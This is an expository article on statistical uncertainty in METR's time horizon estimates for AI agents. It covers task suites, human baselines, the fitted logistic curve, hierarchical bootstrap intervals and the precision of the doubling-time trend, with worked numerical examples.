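# Statistical uncertainty in time horizon estimates for AI agents

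## How a model's time horizon is estimated

A time horizon measures what an AI model can do by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its main figure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives an AI agent a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which sets out the method, estimates the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 seconds and that of o3, a later OpenAI model, at 110 minutes.

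METR publishes each horizon with a 95% interval, and the intervals are wide. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The width matters because people now commonly use the chart of horizons against release dates to argue about how fast AI is advancing, and some compare it to Moore's law. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that every point on the chart is a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement.

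A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long a model can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. Models can also complete tasks longer than their horizon. For example, o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. The estimate applies only to certain kinds of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times lower for computer use that depends on vision.

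### Tasks and human times

A task consists of written instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the result. One task, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about 3 seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. METR's March 2025 suite, known as TH1, has 170 tasks from three sources.

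| Source | Tasks | Human times | Content | Where the human times come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66, in 5 families | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as choosing a file or completing a word of code | Timed attempts by METR staff, 3 or 4 per task |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97, in 46 families | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning | Timed attempts by contractors; researchers' estimates for 21 tasks |
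| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended machine learning research engineering | Fixed at 8 hours, the time limit for the human attempts |

METR wrote the short SWAA tasks because the oldest models fail at all longer tasks. GPT-3 scored zero on all of HCAST and RE-Bench, so it would have no measurable horizon without tasks that take a person a few seconds. Most HCAST tasks take a person more than 4 minutes, which leaves few tasks between half a minute and 4 minutes.

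A task family is a group of similar tasks. The crossword family, for instance, includes building a 3×3 puzzle and a 5×5 one. A model that can do one can often do the other, so two tasks from the same family provide less information than two unrelated tasks.

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite.

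Human times come mostly from baselines, which are timed human attempts at a task. METR collected over 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours, from professional contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. On SWAA, 236 of 249 baselines succeeded, but on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 did.

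For most tasks, METR estimates the human time as the geometric mean of the successful baseline times. If one person needed one hour and another needed four, the estimate is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale and because it predicts models' success better.

METR left out failed attempts because, it said, many people gave up for reasons that don't apply to AI agents, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded moving on quickly. It acknowledges that this probably makes the longer tasks look shorter than they are. When a task has no usable baseline, a researcher or an outside expert estimates how long it would take. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 use such estimates.

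Human completion time also depends on who does the task. On a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR's estimate of two hours for a task is therefore closer to the time a skilled newcomer would need than to the time needed by someone who knows the project.

### Runs

A run is one attempt by a model at one task. The model works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it issue commands, read the results and try again. In TH1, METR made about eight runs per model on each task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now gives the figure as six. Every run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on the task.

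*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, counts 41,629 runs in the TH1 release, but they cover only 170 tasks. Eight runs of one task give much less information about a model than single runs of eight tasks, because a model often either can do a task or cannot. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks with human times between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the 50% success rate that defines the horizon averages over tasks the model reliably does, tasks it reliably fails, and some where the result varies from run to run.

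### The fitted curve

METR could in principle look only at tasks of about two hours and ask whether a model passes half of them, but there are too few tasks at any one length for that. Instead it fits a smooth curve through all of a model's results, from the shortest tasks to the longest. The curve has this form:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task, t is the task's human time, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Taking odds makes the formula easier to use by hand:

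p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.7. For a 4-hour task, h/t is 1/4, so the odds of success are (1/4)^0.7, or about 0.38 to 1. That is a probability of 0.38/1.38, or about 27%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the task length t at which (h/t)^0.7 equals 4. This gives t = 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.7), or about 8 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

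With β = 1 and the same 60-minute horizon, the 4-hour task drops to 20% and the 80% horizon rises to 15 minutes. The models in the 2025 paper had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1, so the worked example is a little flatter than was typical then. (Slopes from different papers need care. Nguyen and Fithian write the same curve with logarithms to base 2, where 0.7 becomes about 0.49.)

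h and β determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately. In the example, the 80% horizon is about 8 minutes, which is 60 minutes divided by about 7¼. The 20% horizon must then be 60 minutes multiplied by the same factor, or about 7¼ hours, regardless of how the model actually performed on tasks of that length.

To find h and β, METR looks for the pair of values that makes the observed results most probable. In symbols, it maximises

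Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

over all tasks, where S is the model's observed success rate on a task, p is the curve's prediction for it, and w is the task's weight. (Until March 2026 the code also contained a penalty on steep slopes, which METR now regards as a mistake.) The weight deals with task families. A task from a family of n tasks gets weight 1/√n, so each task in a family of 16 counts for a quarter of a task that stands alone, and the whole family counts for four such tasks. This is a compromise. With equal weights the family would count 16 times, which would let one kind of problem dominate, and with weights of 1/n it would count once, as if 15 of its tasks had added nothing. The choice turns out not to matter much: a March 2026 analysis by METR found that dropping the weights altogether changes horizons by less than 10%.

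The method borrows from item response theory, which is used in standardised testing to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. METR estimates only ability, and uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task as its difficulty. It can therefore fit each model separately, and adding a new model doesn't change the older horizons. This assumes that human time is a decent proxy for how hard a task is for an AI, which is true on average. Across the TH1 tasks, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rate, though individual tasks can fall far from the curve.

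### From horizons to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their day, against their release dates from 2019 to 2025. Horizons that grow by a constant factor per year lie on a straight line once the vertical axis is logarithmic, so they fitted

ln h = a + b × (release date)

by ordinary least squares. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by b. Their estimate of 207 days corresponds to a slope of about 0.0033 per day, or growth by a factor of roughly 3.4 a year. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons themselves. The trend line is a second fit, and it takes the output of the first as its data.

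### What an interval around a horizon could mean

Anyone who sees "60 minutes, with a 95% interval from 30 to 120" could reasonably take it as an answer to any of these questions:

- What would METR get if it ran the same model on the same tasks again?
- What would it get with a fresh set of tasks of the same general kind?
- How far off could the estimate be because the curve has the wrong shape, or because the human times are wrong?

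METR has some direct evidence on reruns. When it moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software platform, to Inspect, a widely used one from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks on both platforms. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes on Vivaria and 270 on Inspect, and the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 56 and 59. GPT-4o's estimate changed by the largest ratio, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Some of these differences are probably not due to chance, since GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. But the differences are small compared with the published intervals, such as 104 to 1,285 minutes for Opus 4.5 on Vivaria.

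Most of that width comes from the choice of tasks. Two tasks with the same human time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and a suite that happened to include harder ones would yield a lower horizon. The January note on limitations, by a lead author on the 2025 paper, explains the error bars this way. Its author did not know whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Nguyen and Fithian define the "true horizon" by treating the suite as a random sample from a large pool of tasks. For each human time t, there is an average success rate over all the tasks in the pool of that length, and the 50% horizon is the t at which this average falls to one half. The weakness of this definition is that METR built and selected its tasks rather than drawing them at random from a pool. According to the limitations note, the distribution behind the suite is not well defined, so "a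 fresh set of tasks" has to mean something like what the same people would have produced on another try.

METR's published intervals include the variation from both rerunning a model and drawing new tasks, because METR resamples task families, tasks and runs. They are therefore too wide as a guide to reruns alone, as METR pointed out when it compared the two platforms. They do not account for errors in the human times or the choice of a logistic curve, because every resample uses the same recorded times and the same formula. If METR had overestimated the length of all its long tasks, for example, the horizon and both ends of its interval would shift together, and the error would not be visible in the interval.

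## March 2025: resampling families, tasks and runs

Ideally, METR would measure the uncertainty in a horizon by building many similar task suites, running the model on each one, and seeing how much the estimate varied. It has only one suite, so it uses the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that treats the data as a stand-in for the larger pool it came from. The analyst draws new datasets at random from the original data, recalculates the estimate for each, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. The analyst draws with replacement, so a new dataset can include some items two or three times and leave others out.

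METR's data have layers, with runs inside tasks and tasks inside families. The method that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025 resamples all three, which makes it a hierarchical bootstrap. For one model it works like this:

1. Draw families with replacement, as many as the suite contains.
2. From each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement, as many as the family contains.
3. From each drawn task, draw the model's runs with replacement, as many as the model made.
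4. Recompute the task weights, fit the curve to the new dataset, and record the 50% time horizon.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are 10,000 horizons, and sort them. The 95% interval runs from about the 250th value to the 9,750th.

Statisticians call the result a percentile interval. Its endpoints are the same whether the analyst sorts the horizons in minutes or their logarithms, which suits horizon estimates because their errors are multiplicative. For example, an interval from 30 to 120 minutes around an estimate of 60 is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, though not in minutes.

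With 50 families, the chance that a given family does not appear in any of the 50 draws is (1 − 1/50)^50, or about 36%, so a typical resample omits over a third of the families and includes others several times. If a model's horizon depends heavily on a few families, it will vary a lot between resamples depending on how often those families are drawn, and the interval will be wide.

METR's code did not originally recompute the weights for each resample. An issue in its public code repository read "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." Kwa and colleagues used this issue as one of their tests of AI agents on real work. A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes on it and scored a quarter of the marks, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 scored zero on all five of their runs. By March 2026, METR described the weights as recomputed for every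 resample. It is unclear whether the intervals in the 2025 paper were calculated before or after the fix.

When a resample includes the same family twice, its weight depends on whether the copies count as separate families or are merged into one. A family of n tasks normally has a total weight of √n, so two separate copies have a total weight of 2√n. If they are merged into one family of 2n tasks, the total is √(2n), about 29% less. The copies are usually treated as separate, because each draw represents a new family from the pool. Merging them would make the resamples more alike and the interval narrower. METR does not specify in its written description which method it uses.

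### A toy suite

A suite might have three families of two tasks each, where every task takes a person one hour and the model attempts each one four times.

| Family | Task 1 | Task 2 | Family success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 87.5% |
| B | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| C | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 12.5% |

This example fixes the slope β at 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Since all the tasks are one hour long, the fitted horizon is 60 minutes times the odds of success. The model succeeded on 12 of 24 runs, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the horizon is 60 minutes. The families are the same size, so the weights cancel out.

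Suppose the first resample draws families A, C and A again. From the first copy of A it draws task 2 twice, and from C and the second copy of A it draws each task once. It then redraws four runs for each task. A's task 2 originally had three successes in four runs, and its two copies in the first A now get 4 and 3. C's tasks get 0 and 0. In the second copy of A, task 1 must get 4, because it has no failures to draw, and task 2 gets 2. The total is 13 successes in 24 runs, which gives odds of 13 to 11 and a horizon of 71 minutes. Another resample might draw B, C and C, get 6 successes in 24 runs, and give a horizon of 20 minutes.

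Resampling only whole families gives 27 equally likely draws, so the analyst can list every result.

| Success rate | Horizon | Draws out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 420 minutes | 1 |
| 75% | 180 minutes | 3 |
| 62.5% | 100 minutes | 6 |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 7 |
| 37.5% | 36 minutes | 6 |
| 25% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 12.5% | 9 minutes | 1 |

The highest and lowest results each occur in 1 of 27 draws, or 3.7% of the time. Because that is more than 2.5%, the 95% interval covers the full range of possible results, from 9 to 420 minutes. No resample can do better than three copies of A or worse than three copies of C. A fourth family might well be harder than C, but the data can't show that.

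### Why runs are not independent

A simpler method would pool all the runs and treat each as a separate piece of evidence. For N tasks with r runs each and an overall success rate p, the variance of the measured success rate would then be p(1 − p)/(Nr). The correct variance, if tasks are independent of one another, is

p(1 − p)/(Nr) × [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the run correlation. It is 0 if two runs of the same task agree no more often than two runs of different tasks would, and 1 if they always agree.

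GPT-5's results on tasks near its own horizon illustrate the size of the correction. Its runs all had the same outcome on about two-thirds of those tasks, and if it passed the rest half the time on average, ρ is also about two-thirds. With eight runs per task, the bracket comes to 5.7, so the correct standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is 2.4 times the one from pooling. Eight runs of a task give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would cut the standard error by only 3% compared with eight. Runs also tend to agree across METR's data as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of runs are unanimous, against about 60% if runs were independent, a result that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* relies on.

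Results on tasks from the same family tend to be correlated, so an analyst who treats tasks as independent will also get an interval that is too narrow.

AI evaluations outside METR have the same problem. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares simple confidence intervals, bootstraps over individual items and over whole clusters, and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased performance estimates.

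### What each level adds

A made-up suite with known properties shows how much each level of resampling matters. It has ten families of three tasks, the model makes eight runs per task, and its average success rate across the whole pool is 50%. Write A for the variance between families in their underlying success rates, and E for the variance of task results around their family's rate. With K families of n tasks each, the variance of the average success rate is

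(A + E/n)/K

If a fifth of the variation lies between families and all runs of a task agree, a 50% success rate implies A = 0.05 and E = 0.20. The variance is then (0.05 + 0.20/3)/10, or 0.0117, and the standard error is its square root, 0.108. The table compares this with the average standard error an analyst would get from each kind of resampling. The last column keeps the same families but uses a run correlation of two-thirds, so a third of the variation is between runs of the same task.

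| What the analyst resamples | Runs of a task always agree | Run correlation of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 240 runs, pooled | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Runs only, with the tasks fixed | 0 | 0.017 |
| Tasks only, ignoring families | 0.089 | 0.075 |
| Families only, each kept whole | 0.102 | 0.091 |
| Families, then tasks, then runs | 0.122 | 0.107 |
| Actual standard error | 0.108 | 0.096 |

Pooling the runs gives an interval less than a third as wide as it should be. Resampling runs within fixed tasks gives an even narrower interval, which correctly measures only how much the result would change if METR reran the same model on the same tasks. If all runs of each task agree, the result would not change at all.

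Resampling tasks captures most of the uncertainty. Resampling families adds a bit more, and how much more depends on A. If tasks in the same family were no more alike than tasks from different families, A would be zero and resampling families would make almost no difference. Kwa and colleagues also resampled tasks and runs separately, but only to see how each affected when the trend would reach a one-month horizon. They did not use this to break down the interval for any single model.

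In both columns, resampling families alone comes close to the actual standard error and slightly below it, while resampling at all three levels overshoots.

### Counting the same variation twice

The overshoot happens because a family's results already reflect chance variation in which tasks METR wrote and how the model's runs went. Resampling whole families therefore includes that variation, and resampling the tasks and runs within each family adds it again.

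The size of the extra term follows from the same quantities. Resampling whole families gives, on average, a variance of

(K − 1)/K × (A + E/n)/K

which is correct except for the factor (K − 1)/K. This factor arises because the families scatter a little less around their own average than around the true one. Now redraw the tasks within each family. The n tasks scatter around their family's observed average with an expected variance of E(n − 1)/n. Averaging n draws divides this by n, and averaging over K families divides it by K, so the second step adds

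E(n − 1)/(n²K)

In the example, resampling families alone gives a variance of 0.9 × 0.0117 = 0.0105. Resampling tasks as well adds 0.20 × 2/(9 × 10) = 0.0044, for a total of 0.0149. The resulting standard error is 0.122, while the actual one is 0.108, so the interval is about 13% too wide.

A three-level bootstrap can count variation between runs up to three times, once at each step. The effect is limited because averaging over eight runs has already made that variation small. In the right-hand column of the table, redrawing runs accounts for about 3% of the total variance, and the three-level interval is 11% too wide.

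The extra term is zero when every family has one task, because there is nothing to redraw. It is also negligible when families are very large and really differ, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n while A stays the same. The worst case is a suite of large families that don't differ from one another, where the bootstrap doubles the variance from tasks and makes the interval about 41% too wide. HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, averages about two tasks per family. With A and E as above, families of two would make the interval about 15% too wide if there were enough families to ignore the (K − 1)/K factor.

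The double counting probably makes METR's intervals too wide, but not by enough to change how they should be read. For example, if an interval spans a factor of 2 each way and is 13% too wide on a logarithmic scale, the correct factor is about 1.85.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. A 2015 reply on an R mailing list, *bootstraping a mixed-model (lme)*, cites Davison and Hinkley's textbook *Bootstrap Methods and their Application* for the advice that drawing complete clusters works better, at least for normally distributed data. The reply adds that also sampling within clusters makes no difference when they are large, which matches the formula, but that there seems to be no point in doing so. *Bootstrapping clustered data* (Field and Welsh, 2007) gives more formal support for drawing whole clusters. It shows that the cluster bootstrap is consistent under two models of how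 clustered data arise, meaning that its estimate approaches the correct value as the data grow.

An analyst who wants to redraw tasks anyway can correct for the extra variance. Health economists do this in trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. They first shrink the estimates towards the average so that the total variance is correct after both rounds of resampling.

Companies that evaluate language models face the same choice. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) describes five variants of the bootstrap, which differ in how many times the evaluator calls a model on each input and how they use those runs. Among the variants with several calls per input, one keeps all the runs for each resampled input, another resamples those runs as well, and a third picks one of them at random. The third variant gives the uncertainty of an evaluation with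 one call per input, so it overstates the uncertainty of an average over several calls.

One practical advantage of METR's approach over drawing whole families is that it is more cautious when the family labels are imperfect. If a family of 16 tasks is really a mixture of several unrelated kinds, keeping it whole still works on average, but it leaves fewer independent units to draw from than there could be, which makes the estimate of the spread noisier. Redrawing tasks within each family makes that estimate less noisy but too large.

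### The intervals in the first paper

Kwa and colleagues show each model's interval as an error bar on their chart of horizons against release dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable model in the first version of the paper, had a horizon of just under an hour. METR later said that its intervals often extend a factor of 2 in both directions, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet means roughly half an hour to two hours.

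A rough calculation suggests that this is about what a suite of this size should give. Each independent pass or fail carries an amount of information about ln h equal to β²p(1 − p), which is largest for tasks near the model's horizon and falls towards zero for tasks it nearly always passes or nearly always fails. If the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, adding this up gives a standard error for ln h of about

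1/√(βd)

where d is the number of independent results per unit of ln t. HCAST has 97 tasks between 1 minute and 30 hours, a range of 7.5 units, so d is about 13 if every task counts as one independent result. With a slope of 0.8 the standard error is 0.31, and the 95% interval is a factor of 1.8 each way. Counting each of the 46 families as a single result gives a factor of 2.4. If all eight runs of every task were independent, the factor would be only 1.24, and a 60-minute horizon would have an interval from 48 to 74 minutes.

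The calculation ignores the other two sources of tasks, but they add little information about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. The model succeeded on essentially all of the few-second SWAA tasks and on only 4% of runs on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. Its success rate on HCAST was 58%. Nearly all the evidence about where its curve crosses 50% therefore comes from HCAST's 46 families, although the full suite has 170 tasks.

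An interval that extends a factor of 2 in each direction is wider than the gaps between successive models. Kwa and colleagues estimate horizons of 8.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo's November 2023 preview (GPT-4 1106), 9.2 for GPT-4o, 18 for the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29 for the second version, and 39 for o1. Each is less than 2.1 times the one before it, so the intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily. The ranking still has some value because all these models attempted mostly the same tasks, and a harder suite would have lowered all their horizons together. METR resamples separately for each model, so the individual intervals don't show this shared error, which matters for explaining why the trend can be more precise than the individual estimates.

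The intervals for the oldest models also need caution, because they are based on few task families. GPT-3 succeeded on 65% of SWAA runs but failed every longer task, so its horizon depends almost entirely on SWAA, as does GPT-2's. SWAA has 66 tasks but only 5 families, which cover choosing a file, triaging an alert, routing a request, completing a word of code and simple arithmetic. The bootstrap therefore has about five families to resample for these models, and a sixth kind of short task could have changed their horizons a lot.

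GPT-3.5 succeeded on 95% of SWAA runs and 1% of HCAST runs. Its curve must cross 50% somewhere between the two sets, in the range from half a minute to a few minutes, where METR has few tasks. Every resample has this gap and fills it with the same logistic formula, so the interval can look reasonably narrow even though the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Do the intervals cover the truth 95% of the time?

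A 95% interval should contain the true value for 95% of the suites that METR might have built. Percentile intervals tend to be too narrow to achieve this when there are few units to resample. R Doodles' *Bootstrap confidence intervals when sample size is really small* (2020) describes this problem in experimental biology, where samples are often tiny and guides to the bootstrap do not always mention it.

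The shortfall has two causes. The factor (K − 1)/K makes the variance a fifth too small when there are five families, and a spread estimated from so few families is itself very uncertain. For a simple average, the standard remedy is the t-distribution, which widens the interval to allow for this uncertainty, but a percentile interval doesn't allow for it. If the family averages follow a normal distribution and the analyst resamples whole families, the true coverage of a nominal 95% interval is about 85% with 5 families, 90% with 10, and 94% with 46.

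For a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, there are enough families that this is a minor problem. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, the intervals are probably too narrow, unless the double counting widens them enough to compensate. In the example with ten families of three tasks, resampling families alone gives about 90% coverage, and adding the redundant task step brings it back to roughly 95%. The errors cancel there because of the numbers chosen, and they would cancel less well with larger families or fewer of them.

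These figures are for a simple average, whereas METR fits a two-parameter curve with unequal weights. An analyst could check METR's intervals directly by inventing a pool of tasks and a model with a known horizon, generating many suites from the pool, running the full three-level bootstrap on each one, and counting how often the interval contains the known horizon. The robustness checks that Kwa and colleagues list change the curve, the weights, the human times and the choice of tasks, but do not include a test of this kind.

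General theory doesn't settle the matter either. Consistency describes what happens as the data grow, so it offers no guarantee for a suite with five relevant families. Field and Welsh describe published simulation results as encouraging for some of the methods and the theoretical results as limited and more mixed. They also note that the statistician Peter McCullagh reached negative conclusions about using this kind of bootstrap on clustered data.

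## March 2025: why the doubling time was called more precise than any horizon

In METR's March 2025 paper, the intervals around individual horizons extend about a factor of 2 in each direction, but the interval around the doubling time is much tighter. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the frontier horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. The 95% interval runs from 166 to 240 days, so both ends are within 20% of the estimate.

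The interval for the doubling time comes from adding one stage to the bootstrap. Each of the 10,000 resamples gives every model a new horizon, and refitting the least-squares trend line to those horizons gives a new doubling time. The interval is the middle 95% of these doubling times.

The first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues gave 212 days, with an interval from 171 to 249. The current version adds o3, which has the longest horizon of any model in the data, and the estimate moved by only five days. (The larger TH1.1 suite later gave METR about 196 days.)

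The doubling time matters more than any single horizon for long-range forecasts. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose 39-minute horizon is about eight doublings short of a working month (167 hours). At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would come one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would come 4.8 years later.

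### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Kwa and colleagues reason that a resample with many easy tasks will raise every model's horizon, and one with many hard tasks will lower them all. This moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so they are more confident in the slope than in any one horizon.

The algebra is short. Let x be a model's release date in years and y the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, with x̄ and ȳ as their averages over all the models. The slope of the least-squares line, in doublings per year, is

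b = Σ(x − x̄)y / Σ(x − x̄)²

and the doubling time is 1/b years. Now suppose that each y in a resample contains three kinds of error, so that it becomes

y + s + k(y − ȳ) + e

Here s is the same for every model, k(y − ȳ) grows steadily with the length of the horizon, and e is specific to one model. In the formula for the slope, s is multiplied by Σ(x − x̄), which is zero because deviations from an average always sum to zero. The new slope is therefore

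(1 + k)b + Σ(x − x̄)e / Σ(x − x̄)²

The common shift s cancels out. The model-specific errors remain, but if they are independent with standard deviation σ, they add a standard error of only σ/√Σ(x − x̄)², which gets smaller as the models spread over more years. The factor (1 + k) changes the slope of the line, and adding more models does not reduce this effect. With k = 0.1, a doubling time of 207 days becomes 188 days.

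Changing the success threshold has almost exactly the same effect as s. The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons, but they double every 204 days.

Errors in task length distorted the doubling time when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from open-source software. Its human times are annotators' guesses, not timed attempts. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks labelled "under 15 minutes", a geometric mean of 33 minutes. The method had assigned tasks with that label a length of 3.9 minutes. The assigned length was about right for two tasks labelled "1 to 4 hours". Because the easy tasks were treated as much shorter than they were, weaker models got horizons that were much too short, while stronger models were barely affected. GPT-4 1106 has a horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 8.6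 minutes on METR's tasks, and o1 has horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. OpenAI released the two models 395 days apart, so a line through these two points alone gives a doubling time of about 73 days on SWE-bench Verified and 180 days on METR's tasks.

### Two models a year apart

To see how much the cancellation can help, suppose a lab releases two models a year apart, and the second has a horizon eight times as long as the first. That is three doublings in a year, or one every four months. Suppose also that the base-2 logarithm of each horizon has a standard error of 0.5, so each model's 95% interval spans about a factor of 2 each way.

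If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 doublings. The 95% interval is then 3 ± 1.39 doublings a year, which corresponds to a doubling time between 2.7 and 7.4 months. If the errors have correlation ρ, the standard error is 0.5 × √(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.32 when ρ = 0.8.

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard error of the difference, in doublings | 95% interval for the doubling time |
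|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 2.7 to 7.4 months |
| 0.38 | 0.56 | 2.9 to 6.3 months |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 3.3 to 5.0 months |

The intervals for the individual horizons are the same in all three rows, so an analyst can't tell from the two models' error bars alone which row applies.

The middle row uses a correlation that Kwa and colleagues measured. For each model and task, they calculated the excess success rate, which is how much better or worse the model did than its fitted curve predicts, as a fraction of the prediction. The average correlation of these values between pairs of models is 0.38. (For raw success rates it is 0.71, but much of that only reflects the fact that every model does worse on longer tasks.)

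The correlation of excess success differs somewhat from the correlation between errors in the horizons. It averages over all pairs of models, including those of very different ability, and dividing by the predicted rate gives a lot of weight to tasks that the curve predicts a model will fail. For models released close together, the correlation between horizon errors is probably higher than 0.38. Still, 0.38 is far from 0.8, and at 0.38 the cancellation narrows the interval for the slope by only about a fifth. METR's January 2026 limitations note says only that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" because their performance is correlated.

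### The full trend from 2019 to 2025

A shift in horizons leaves the slope unchanged only if it affects every model on the chart equally, and over six years no resample does that. The horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 depend on SWAA, and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its contemporaries on HCAST. If a resample includes easier HCAST tasks, the horizons of models from GPT-4 onwards get longer while those of GPT-2 and GPT-3 do not change, so the line becomes steeper.

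The release dates give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The 12 frontier models are GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, and seven models from 2024 and early 2025. Because most of the models are recent, the two earliest, GPT-2 and GPT-3, have a lot of leverage. GPT-2 alone accounts for 45% of Σ(x − x̄)², where x is the release date, and the two together account for 68%.

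Suppose again that each log horizon has a standard error of 0.5 doublings. There are three simple possibilities for how the errors relate to one another:

- If all 12 models share exactly the same error, it cancels and contributes nothing to the uncertainty in the doubling time.
- If the errors are all independent, the 95% interval around 207 days runs from about 191 to 226.
- If GPT-2 and GPT-3 share one error, the nine models from GPT-4 onwards share another, and GPT-3.5 has its own, the interval runs from about 180 to 244.

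The third is the closest to how the task suite works and to the published interval of 166 to 240. It is wider than the second, so over the whole period, shared error probably makes the doubling time less certain than independent errors would. The argument about easy and hard resamples suggests the opposite.

I think the doubling time is precise mainly because the horizons grew so much. They rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300 or nearly 12 doublings, so an error of one doubling at either end is small by comparison. METR's January 2026 note also explains that imprecise estimates are enough to infer the rate of improvement because the horizons span several orders of magnitude.

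According to the same note, whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds makes no difference to the result, because the slope would be similar. With the release dates above, 0.5 seconds would give a doubling time of about 186 days and 3 seconds about 214. The difference is small for a sixfold uncertainty, but it is more than a third of the width of the published interval.

The cancellation of shared errors matters much more over a short period. The seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 all depend mainly on the same HCAST tasks, but they span less than a year, so the errors are large relative to the growth in that time. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024. At that pace, with a standard error of 0.5 for each model, the interval for seven models would be 98 to 267 days if their errors were independent and 119 to 180 days if the errors had a correlation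 of 0.8. Estimates for short periods are also less stable in practice. The first version of the paper gave 104 days for models from 2024, so that estimate changed by more than a third between versions, while the long-run estimate changed by 2%.

### Joint and independent resampling

An analyst can bootstrap a trend in two ways. In joint resampling, the analyst draws one set of families and tasks for each resample and applies it to every model before fitting the line. Only the runs are drawn separately, because each model has its own. In independent resampling, every model gets its own draw of families and tasks, so GPT-4o might get an easy set while o1 gets a hard one in the same resample. Independent resampling removes all shared error from the calculation.

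The paper and a later METR note seem to conflict on whether METR uses the same task draws for every model. Kwa and colleagues explain the trend interval by saying that a draw of easy tasks raises the estimates for all models, which is true only if the models share their draws. In March 2026, however, METR wrote that it constructs confidence intervals "independently for each LLM".

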